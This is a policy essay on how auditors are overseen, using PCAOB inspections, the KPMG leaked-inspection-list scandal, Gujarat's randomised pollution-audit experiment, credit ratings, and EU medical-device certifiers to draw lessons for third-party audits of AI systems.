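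The most detailed evidence concerns audits of internal controls, which are the checks that should stop false figures getting into a company's accounts. An auditor that finds a material weakness in these controls must issue an "adverse opinion". These opinions became rarer between 2005 and 2009, and the SEC suspected that auditors were missing problems. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to examine this part of the audit more closely.

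DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied fiscal years 2010 to 2013. For each audit firm, they calculated the share of inspected audits in which inspectors had found fault with the work on internal controls. They then tested whether a firm issued more adverse opinions after a bad report, controlling for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in the same year.

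Audit firms responded to criticism by giving adverse opinions more often. The predicted chance that a client would get one was 2.0% after a good inspection report (10th percentile for faults found) and 5.2% after a bad one (90th percentile).

Auditors might have issued more adverse opinions just to look tough. DeFond and Lennox tested this by looking at companies whose accounts were materially wrong at the time, since such errors imply that a company's controls have failed. These companies were more likely to get an adverse opinion after inspectors criticized their auditors. Audit fees also rose, which is consistent with auditors doing more work, although the rise was statistically significant only for audit firms that the PCAOB inspected every year. Issuing more adverse opinions did not lead to a better inspection report the next time, so firms had little reason to issue unwarranted ones.

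The published version (2017) acknowledges that earlier research had generally found little evidence that American audits improved after inspection. It also cites research in which few American clients changed auditors after a bad inspection report, which is hard to reconcile with the finding in Erinc's thesis that good inspection results attract clients. The pressure to improve may come from inside the firm rather than from clients, since auditors say in interviews that a bad inspection hurts their pay and chances of promotion.

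### Reading the deficiency rates

The PCAOB's most widely quoted number is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Clients of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) make up about 80% of US stock market value, and the four firms' deficiency rates have changed a great deal. The figures for 2020 and 2021 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, and the later ones from the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

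| Year of inspection | Share of inspected Big Four audits with a Part I.A deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

The PCAOB published its latest results, for 2025, in August 2026. Deloitte and EY had deficiencies in 5% of inspected audits, PwC in 9% and KPMG in 13%. The rates were far higher at the other two firms inspected every year, at 33% for Grant Thornton and 34% for BDO, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. Across firms of all sizes, the rate was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Auditors of brokerage firms did worst, with faults in 66% of the brokerage audits that inspectors selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

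The PCAOB picks most of the audits it inspects because they look risky and only some at random, so the deficiency rates of 8% for the Big Four and 66% for brokerage audits can't be applied to all such audits. Suppose that 30% of a firm's risky audits are deficient and 6% of its ordinary ones. If three quarters of the inspected audits are risky, the published rate will be 24%. If only a quarter are, it will be 12%, even though the firm's work is the same.

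A deficiency also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB notes in its 2026 report on Deloitte, where it found deficiencies in three of 64 audits. The auditor may have signed correct accounts without doing enough to know that they were correct, which is still a serious failure. The Center for Audit Quality adds in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the reports aren't a comprehensive assessment of a firm. That is true, although the Center speaks for the audit profession and the point suits the profession's interests.

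The rate also depends on how strict the inspectors are. It more than doubled between 2020 and 2022 and then fell by more than two thirds by 2025. Auditing could have become much worse and then much better, or inspectors could have become stricter and then more lenient. Readers can't tell which from the published reports.

An audit firm and its clients can use the rates to start a conversation, and the PCAOB can use them to decide where to look next. To estimate the quality of all audits, the PCAOB would need to publish a separate rate for the audits it chooses at random.

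### KPMG and the stolen inspection lists

Inspection deters bad work only if auditors don't know which audits the inspectors will read. Suppose a firm carries out 1,000 audits and the PCAOB inspects 64. If the list is secret, each audit has about a 6% chance of inspection, so the firm has some reason to do them all carefully. A firm that gets the list can perfect those 64 and neglect the other 936 without risk.

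In 2015 KPMG, which had been doing worse in inspections than its rivals, hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had worked on inspections of KPMG. He took confidential papers with him, including a list of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year. The Act's cooling-off rule didn't cover his move, because it applies only to people who leave an auditor for its client. A second PCAOB employee, Cynthia Holder, followed him to KPMG. A third, Jeffrey Wada, stayed at the PCAOB and leaked later lists while he was looking for a job at KPMG.

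Senior people at KPMG then had staff recheck the audits on the 2016 list and improve the working papers before inspectors saw them. The scheme ended in early 2017, when a KPMG partner learned that one of her audits was on the new list and reported it. KPMG's lawyers told the SEC and the PCAOB, and the firm dismissed several partners, including the head of its American audit practice.

Prosecutors charged six people. Four pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, one of KPMG's most senior audit partners, of wire fraud. Middendorf was sentenced to a year and a day in prison, and Wada to nine months. A federal appeals court later ruled in another case that a regulator's confidential plans aren't property under the fraud laws, which undermined the legal theory behind these convictions. KPMG paid the SEC a $50M penalty in 2019, which also covered a separate scandal in which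 its auditors had shared answers to training exams, some on ethics.

KPMG used the prospect of well-paid jobs to compromise its overseer, the PCAOB, much as clients use it to influence auditors. This differs from the usual worry about auditors, which is that they go easy on their clients. The PCAOB learned of the scheme because somebody inside KPMG spoke up, not through its own inspections.

Auditors can also anticipate inspections without stolen lists, because the inspections that audit firms run on their own work are often predictable. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, a study that the PCAOB lists among its published research, found that teams put extra work into the audits that the firm later inspected, which improved their ratings. After a good rating they returned to their old level of effort, but after a bad one they worked harder on that client in future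 years.

### Costs, paperwork and the Big Four

Critics think the PCAOB costs too much. Christina Ho, then a board member, said its budget grew by about 40% between 2022 and 2025, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, says the levy that funds it works as a tax on public companies. If the whole 2026 budget of $362.1M went on 930 inspections, each would cost about $390,000. That overstates the cost of an inspection, since the budget also pays for setting standards and disciplining auditors, but it gives an idea of what close oversight costs.

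Higher audit fees may cost companies more than the levy does. The PCAOB's first standard for auditing internal controls made auditors duplicate work, and companies complained about the fees. The PCAOB looked into the complaints during its 2006 inspections and found them justified. In 2007 it introduced a simpler standard that let auditors concentrate on the main risks. Within two years the SEC was worried that auditors were missing too much, and the PCAOB then began the stricter inspections that DeFond and Lennox studied. This illustrates how hard it is to set the right level of strictness in advance, even for a board that can revise its own rules and has inspectors to report on how they are working.

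Auditors also complain of box-ticking. They say in interviews that most deficiencies reflect honest differences of judgement, or that they did the work but didn't write it down. The PCAOB disputes this, saying that it doesn't fault reasonable judgements and that it considers other persuasive evidence when paperwork is missing. The results in DeFond and Lennox support the PCAOB's account. If poor note-taking had been the auditors' only fault, fixing it would not have led them to find more weaknesses at companies whose accounts were wrong.

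The complaint about market concentration is harder to answer. Some small audit firms left the market for listed companies after the Act. Citing their own earlier research, DeFond and Lennox describe these firms as low-quality. If so, their departure helped investors. But the fixed costs of compliance are a heavier burden for small firms than for big ones, and the poor published rates at BDO and Grant Thornton give large companies little reason to leave the Big Four.

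Concentration also weakens the PCAOB's strongest punishment, which is revoking a firm's registration. After Andersen's collapse, only four firms could audit the largest companies. If one of them lost its registration, thousands of clients would need a new auditor. Many would have three or fewer to choose from, because a firm can't audit a company to which it sells banned services. KPMG kept its registration after the scandal over the lists. A small firm has more reason to fear losing its registration, because its removal would have little effect on the market.

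NTIA concluded in 2024 that the American system of accounting oversight had proved "relatively effective", and some advocates of a similar board for AI agree. The US government has since become less convinced.

### The PCAOB since 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then changed the PCAOB's leadership. Its chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July 2025, and in January 2026 the SEC named a new chairman and three new members, leaving only one member of the old board. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent forty years at EY. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said he expected "sensible, efficient oversight of auditors" from the new board.

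The 2026 budget was 9.4% lower than the year before, and the levy fell by 18.4%. The chair's pay dropped by 52% and other members' pay by 42%. The PCAOB planned to cut its staff from 864 to 817 over the year, according to its *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*. These cuts shrink the PCAOB but come nowhere near closing it. Kara Stein, another departing board member, warned that it could struggle to keep talented staff.

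Fines on auditors have fallen more sharply than funding. The SEC and the PCAOB imposed $17.9M in total in 2025, down 66%, according to BriefGlance's *Auditor Enforcement Drops 33% in 2025*, and the PCAOB imposed 98% of its fines for the year before Williams left. One year in which the leadership changed is weak evidence of a trend. But in March 2026 the SEC advertised jobs in a new group to investigate auditors, and the National Law Review article suggested that the main responsibility for disciplining them might be moving to the SEC.

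However, the PCAOB has kept its enforcement division. On 30 September 2026, a federal court in Washington ruled for the PCAOB against two anonymous auditors who had challenged its disciplinary proceedings (Plotnick, 2026, *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win*). In November, the PCAOB split the division into five units, including one called "super intelligence" (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

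Its plans for inspection are a bigger change. According to the PCAOB's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan*, the new leadership wants inspectors to spend more time on firms' quality control systems. Logothetis compares the PCAOB to the American aviation regulator and thinks its main job is to prevent crashes. He would have inspectors reviewing an audit of Coca-Cola concentrate on income tax, where he sees the most risk. He says in CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis addresses the board's credibility problem* that inspections will be as rigorous as before and may cover more files.

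A good quality control system should improve every audit a firm does, which is a reason to inspect it. But the PCAOB has also proposed dropping a 2024 rule requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate these systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. It would then rely more on the firms' own controls, with one fewer outside check on them. In August 2026 it announced the closure of its Office of the Investor Advocate, as Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*.

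In November 2026 the board approved its plan through 2030 and a 2027 budget of $350M, about an eighth less than in 2025. The SEC still has to approve the budget, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026).

The Big Four's deficiency rate fell to 8% during this upheaval, and better auditing probably doesn't explain all of the fall, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog post. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been between 14% and 17%. EY's results changed the most. Inspectors found deficiencies in 18 of the 64 EY audits they reviewed in 2024 and in three of 64 in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. The blog post puts the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 6,000. That more or less rules out luck, but not a change in which audits the PCAOB picked.

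The dates of the reports are also odd. In 2025 the PCAOB dated all four reports the same day in February and published a staff study explaining the improvement. In 2026 it dated Deloitte's and KPMG's reports 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July, and published no such study. One possible explanation is that firms persuaded the board to remove findings that its inspectors had proposed. The post presents this as speculation, and nobody has produced evidence of it. Firms have a legal right to challenge findings, and some of the challenges may have been justified.

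The public cannot settle the matter because the Act makes the drafts and the firms' objections confidential. But an audit firm may show them to its clients' audit committees, and the post urges the committees to ask for them.

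## Who chooses and pays: pollution auditors in Gujarat

The PCAOB inspects American accounting firms, but the audited company still chooses and pays its auditor. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, four economists and the state's environmental regulator stopped a random half of a group of polluting factories from choosing or paying their own auditors. Independent engineers then repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check whether the reports were true. The results appear in Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Evidence this direct is rare, because in most fields nobody can find out how many audit reports are false.

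### The old system

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, unhappy with the results of the board's inspections, introduced a yearly environmental audit for plants likely to pollute heavily. Engineering colleges audited the worst class of plants, and private firms audited the next class, which the experiment studied. An audit team visited a plant for about a day in each of three seasons. It sampled the waste water and the gas from the boiler chimney, then sent the board the readings and advice on reducing pollution.

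The scheme's rules included several safeguards. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor that filed a false report. But the plant hired and paid the auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditor's readings.

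Audit fees were suspiciously low. Auditors and plant owners told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants that stayed in the old system during the experiment paid about $480 on average, while the visits and laboratory tests for a typical textile plant should have cost around $800. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. This resembles the earlier bargain in Bac and Kucuksenel's model, where the supervisor agrees not to look.

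Nobody involved had a high opinion of the system. The HKS Case Program (2016) at Harvard quotes an official who had a "gut feeling" that some auditors were holding back, "but we had no proof". The board gave the audit reports only a cursory review because it didn't believe them. In 2005 a group of plant owners sued to end the audits, complaining that the board never did anything with the reports, but the High Court ruled against them in 2010.

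### What the experiment changed

The sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were subject to private audits. About nine in ten of those that filed reports were textile factories. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants in a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
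- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover proper measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to back-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places by the same methods, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, the auditor's fee depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks.

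To score accuracy, the researchers took the difference between the auditor's reading and the back-check for each pollutant. They divided it by the normal spread of that pollutant's readings so that they could average the scores across pollutants measured in different units. The more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700. The average stayed at $900, so the bonus did not raise total fees.

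In terms of the earlier worked example, random assignment stops the plant from dismissing its auditor, and back-checks raise the chance of detection. In the first year, auditors knew that the board would use the back-checks for quality control, but nobody had yet told them what penalty they would face if they did badly.

The researchers also needed to know how honest auditors were under the old system, so near the end of the second year the colleges back-checked some plants under that system too. The colleges didn't warn the auditors, and the results didn't affect anyone's pay.

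### How many reports were false

The legal limit for fine particles from a boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but back-checks found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while back-checks found 59%.

Auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, but the true readings didn't. If plants had spent just enough on filters to stay legal, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level that most plants could just meet, the true readings would have bunched there too. Auditors apparently made up figures that were low enough to pass without looking remarkable. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, presumably because inventing a passing figure cost less than measuring a very low value.

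The table gives both groups' results at the end of the second year. The figures for all pollutants are derived from Duflo and colleagues' regression estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants: readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Particles: plants just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
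| Particles: plants just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut this by about 80%, to 5%. For every 100 breaches the back-checkers found, auditors reported about 35 under the old system and 86 under the new one. Some dishonesty remained under the new system, since auditors still reported far too many particle readings just below the limit.

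The auditors' average readings also became more accurate. Under the old system they were 0.30 standard deviations below the back-checks (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). The new system closed about 70% of that gap.

The new system's results cannot be fully explained by it attracting more honest firms, because the same firms reported differently under each system. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems, up from nine in the first. These firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. Whether they were truthful or lenient depended on who had hired them and whether anyone might check their work. Screening auditors for good character would not have revealed this, and the board's own certification had not.

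### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, reports a 28% fall in air and water pollution together. The article shows a clear fall only for water pollution. The fall in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

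Nearly all of the average reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which again could have been chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings shrank the fall to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers had reason to believe those readings, though, because the plants had a record of violations and their other pollutants were also very high.

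The board's penalties probably explain the pattern. When its own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over a limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. An accurate audit report therefore exposed a very dirty plant to a high risk of these penalties, but gave a plant slightly over the limit little reason to spend money on filters.

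Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and that the benefits of cleaner air and water were worth $7,300. They call these estimates far from definitive, and the cost figure includes what plants spent on equipment to reduce pollution but not their other spending on reducing it.

### Which change did the work?

The effects of the individual reforms can't be properly separated, because every plant in the new system got the whole package and 473 plants were too few to test each part on its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work, so back-checks alone would be a weak deterrent. Random assignment alone would leave fees too low to pay for real measurements. Without checking, an auditor could keep a higher fee or pass some of it back to the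 plant, and report whatever the plant wanted.

The bonus for accuracy started a year after the rest of the new system, which gives some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling as plants cleaned up, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. There was no similar jump in the old system. This suggests that paying for accuracy made auditors more honest, but the bonus wasn't randomised, and something else could have changed for the plants in the new system at the same time.

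Auditors in the new system reported more pollution from the first season, before any bonus existed, so assignment, central payment and back-checks must together have had some effect.

A little evidence suggests that back-checks improve accuracy on their own. In the final season, auditors became more accurate at plants in the old system if the engineering colleges had recently back-checked one of the auditors' clients, apparently because they realised that someone might check those plants too. Duflo and colleagues treat this evidence as tentative.

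Higher pay alone looks the least likely explanation. Audit firms that worked under both systems had the extra income whichever plant they were auditing, yet they were more honest only at plants in the new system. Measuring properly also cost auditors about $520 more per plant, while the new fee was only about $420 higher, so the average auditor had no large new profit to protect. The article cites a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was fairly high.

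### Did the reform last?

Gujarat's pollution board approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015, according to *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms*, a summary by 3ie, which helped to fund the research. The revised scheme included random assignment of auditors, a predetermined fee and rechecks of their work. Since March 2015, software has picked the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits a plant. The plants now pay a fixed amount, according to J-PAL.

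The state may not have kept all the reforms that the experiment tested. J-PAL's press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* names random assignment and double-checking, and describes them as "part of those tested". Both 3ie and J-PAL have an interest in presenting the experiment as a success.

India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), was more critical of the scheme in its *Performance Audit Report of “Air Pollution Control by Government of Gujarat”* (2022). The board still assigned auditors every year, but the CAG found that the audit reports didn't assess how much pollution an industry was likely to cause and that the public couldn't see the information. Lokmat Times quotes the CAG's criticism that the reports left out data on chimney emissions, "defeating the very purpose" of the scheme. The CAG also found that the board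 had lost many staff, which had harmed its monitoring.

This criticism is about what auditors put in their reports, not whether they lie. Someone would need to compare new audit reports with back-checks, as the researchers did in 2010, to learn whether auditors are still honest. Duflo and colleagues warned that the effect might fade over a longer period, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

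In August 2025 the Indian government adopted national rules for environmental audits. An official agency certifies, trains and oversees auditors, who get their assignments at random (Vision IAS's summary for civil-service candidates, *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, 2025). It is too early to judge the results, but Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that unclear lines of authority and a lack of transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

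### What happened when rating agencies began charging borrowers

Credit rating agencies do a similar job to auditors. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and investors and regulators rely on the grades. Investors used to pay for the grades by subscription. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

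Jiang and colleagues found that when S&P raised its ratings in 1974, it did so only for bonds where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, because the expected fee was larger or the issuer's credit was weaker. S&P might have raised its ratings for some other reason, but a general change in its methods wouldn't obviously have affected only those bonds.

However, the comparison has no equivalent of a back-check, so it shows that ratings rose but not which set of ratings was right. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes evidence that a paying investor's position can bias a rating too, though the bias was smaller when the rated company's investors were more sophisticated. Having the report's users pay instead of the auditee may therefore replace one bias with another. The pool in Gujarat avoided this because neither the auditees nor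 the reports' users funded it.

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) comes closer to measuring accuracy. Moody's and S&P had long dominated the business, and American legislators and regulators had called for more competition. Then a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival. As Fitch grew, the ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. They also corresponded less closely to the interest rates investors demanded, which reflect investors' estimate of risk.

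Fitch's growth wasn't an experiment, so other changes in the same years may have affected the result. But the result agrees with what Geng and colleagues found about competing audit firms, and opinion shopping could explain both.

Duflo and colleagues cite two more studies of credit ratings. One compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. The other found that, within a single agency, the surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and that the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

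### The plan for a public board to assign rating agencies

Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave their top grade to many securities built from poor-quality mortgages, and investors lost enormous sums when the securities failed. In 2010 Senator Al Franken proposed taking the choice of agency away from the issuer. HousingWire reported that an issuer of a complex security would submit it to a board under the SEC, and the board would randomly assign an agency to give the first rating. The issuer could still buy further ratings, but the first would come from an agency it hadn't chosen.

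The Senate passed the amendment with support from both parties, but it didn't survive intact in the final law, the Dodd-Frank Act. CEPR, a left-leaning think tank that supported the plan, blames Barney Frank, the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, for delaying it by requiring a study first. The industry also opposed the plan, according to GlobalCapital's *Industry Gears Up Opposition To Franken Amendment*.

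The Act required the SEC to study the idea and then adopt it unless it found an alternative that would better serve the public and investors, according to the law firm Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*. The study had to consider how to set the agencies' fees and whether a government role would create moral hazard, in that investors might take less care because they trusted the government's choice.

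The SEC's staff published the *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* in December 2012, and the SEC's commissioners expressed no view on it. According to the law firm Orrick, the report considered three options: the SEC could set up the assignment system, change an existing programme that encouraged agencies to rate securities without being hired, or find payment methods that rewarded accuracy. The staff chose none of them and recommended a roundtable, which the SEC held in May 2013. The provision was still in the US Code in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings*, but the SEC has never set up the board.

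So nobody showed that assignment would fail. Congress replaced the requirement with a study and an option not to impose it, and the SEC dropped the matter after the roundtable. If a proposal for AI leaves outside appointment for a regulator to consider later, it could easily be dropped too.

There was also a serious case against the plan. Random assignment removes an honest reason to do good work, because an agency that gets steady business from the board whatever its record has no need to be accurate. Gujarat dealt with this by checking auditors and paying the accurate ones more. A rating board could have used defaults to check and reward agencies, though it might have had to wait years for enough of them. The Progressive Policy Institute, another think tank, makes a weaker argument, that issuer-paid ratings give investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes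 that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. But an agency can rank securities correctly and still rate all of them too highly.

### What carries over to AI audits

The main warning for AI from Gujarat's old system is that a scheme can certify auditors, rotate them and threaten to strike off the dishonest ones, yet still produce mostly worthless reports if the developer picks the auditor and nobody checks the results. Low fees would be an early sign of trouble. An overseer could collect the prices of AI audits, compare them with what the tests cost to run, and treat any audit priced below that cost as suspect.

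Back-checks carry over to AI audits only in part. A second team can repeat a pollution reading within days, by a standard method and at modest cost. Some AI tests can be repeated this way too. A second team can put the same questions to the same version of a model, or recalculate from the same records how often a hiring program recommended women and men. A model's answers vary between runs, but pollution also varies, and the back-checkers in Gujarat dealt with this by comparing averages over many readings. The developer would have to keep the tested version available with the same settings and safeguards, or an honest auditor could fail a back-check because the model had changed.

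Other tests are too expensive for an overseer to repeat in 20% of audits. For example, an evaluator might have to recruit volunteers and supervise them for weeks to find out whether a model helps amateurs carry out dangerous laboratory work.

Manheim and colleagues want auditors to ask many questions that no measurement can settle, such as whether the company takes safety seriously and whether its reasons for releasing a model are good enough. If a second auditor disagrees with the first on such a question, the overseer can't tell which of them is wrong, or whether either is. Paying auditors for agreeing with the back-checker would teach them to guess the back-checker's opinion. An overseer could still check the facts behind a judgement, such as whether the auditor interviewed the staff it listed and whether the safeguards it described were switched on. To check the judgement itself, the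 overseer would have to fall back on inspections like the PCAOB's.

Outside appointment doesn't need a repeatable measurement, so it should work in more settings, but it needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, and hundreds of plants, mostly in the same industry. The hiring software industry might come close to those numbers. But only a few companies build the most capable models, and only a few evaluators can test them well. If just three evaluators are qualified, random assignment will often send the same one back to the same developer, and both will know this. The choice would shrink further if an evaluator also worked for a competitor or couldn't meet the developer's security requirements.

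Yearly reassignment suits pollution auditors better than AI auditors, because a pollution team needs only a day to sample a plant. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor has to learn a client's affairs. The developer still couldn't dismiss the auditor during the assignment, and the auditor would gain nothing by pleasing the developer if the developer had no say in the next appointment.

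The pool also needs funding. For the experiment, the researchers raised the money, and Gujarat later made the plants pay a fixed amount. A pool for AI evaluators would need a similarly compulsory source of funding, as would an AI standards board.

Even with honest auditors, the plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution only where they had reason to fear penalties. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten plants in the study. An AI developer that expects no consequences from a bad report likewise has much less reason to change its model.

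## Certifiers and their accreditors: medical devices, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42006

Many industries check their auditors through a chain of organisations. A certifier audits a company against a published standard and issues a certificate if the company passes. An accreditor checks that the certifier is competent and impartial, and accreditors from different countries review one another.

EU law allows each member state only one national accreditor, which can't make a profit or compete with certifiers. A certifier normally has to apply in its own country, so it can't look for an easier accreditor abroad. The accreditor reads a sample of the certifier's files and watches its auditors at work. Foreign accreditors visit to review the national accreditor, and if it passes, other countries recognise its accreditations.

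Accreditors have a reason to be lenient with colleagues who may review them next, as did the American accounting firms that reviewed one another before 2002. But accreditors don't compete for clients, so they have less to gain from leniency than the firms did.

For some risky products, EU law requires an outside certifier and also involves a public authority. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator with duties under the EU's AI Act, explains in *Notification* that this authority verifies the certifier and then notifies the European Commission and the other member states. The certifier is therefore called a notified body.

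Most of these checks cover procedures. The accreditor checks whether the certifier follows its procedures for checking whether the company follows its own procedures. Everyone in the chain can do this without testing the product.

### The PIP breast implants

For about nine years, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. The French authorities discovered this in 2010 and PIP went bankrupt. Several hundred thousand women around the world had received its implants. In 2013 a French court sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

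PIP had a valid certificate throughout. In 1997 it appointed the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking implants. The law required TÜV Rheinland to approve this system, examine the design file and inspect the company periodically. TÜV Rheinland could also make unannounced visits and test implants, but didn't have to.

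According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived.

TÜV Rheinland failed to discover the fault, and no court found that it knew about the fraud. But it had little incentive to look harder, because checking invoices and testing implants costs money, and a certifier that did more than the law required would have been more expensive than its rivals.

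A manufacturer could choose a notified body in any member state and get a certificate valid throughout the EU, so it could shop across borders for a lenient certifier. National authorities also had limited reason to be strict with certifiers when the devices they approved mostly went to patients abroad. But it's not clear that PIP chose TÜV Rheinland for its leniency, and it was normal for a French company to use a German certifier.

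### What the courts decided

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000 because PIP was insolvent. She argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. The German courts asked the EU's highest court what the law required of a notified body.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. If it had evidence that a device might not comply, however, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but that national law determines when patients can claim damages from them.

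Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim because TÜV Rheinland had received no such warning. In another PIP case in 2020, the same court accepted that patients could in principle sue a certifier, and it sent the case back for a new hearing.

The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* describes how a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it. One French appeal court overturned that judgment in 2015, but another found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. A certifier's liability for the same audits therefore depended partly on where the patient sued.

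Under the EU court's rule, a certifier must investigate once it has evidence of a problem, but often it will find that evidence only by investigating. A certifier that looks less is therefore likely to see fewer warnings and have less to do. Informa Pharma Intelligence's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reports that the judgment left people unsure whether certifiers still needed to make unannounced visits. By then, the EU was already replacing the old rules.

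### What the EU changed

In 2013 the Commission introduced joint assessments of medical-device certifiers. Officials from the Commission and other member states joined the national authority when it examined a certifier. This made it harder for a country to be lenient with its own certifiers.

The Commission also recommended that certifiers visit manufacturers without warning at least once every three years. Certifiers were to test samples and compare the amount of approved raw material a company had bought with the number of products it had made. At PIP, that comparison could have exposed the fraud even if staff had hidden all the industrial silicone.

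The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 turned much of this into binding law. Certifiers must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples. Lead auditors must generally hand over to someone else after three years in a row. To discourage manufacturers from shopping around, the regulation bars them from applying to two certifiers at once for the same assessment. They must also disclose whether another certifier has refused them or they withdrew an earlier application.

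The manufacturer still chooses and pays the certifier, however.

### Fewer certifiers and long queues

About 80 certifiers could assess medical devices before the reforms. By 2017, after the first joint assessments, there were fewer than 60. Every certifier then had to qualify again under the new Regulation. When it took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, only about 20 had done so.

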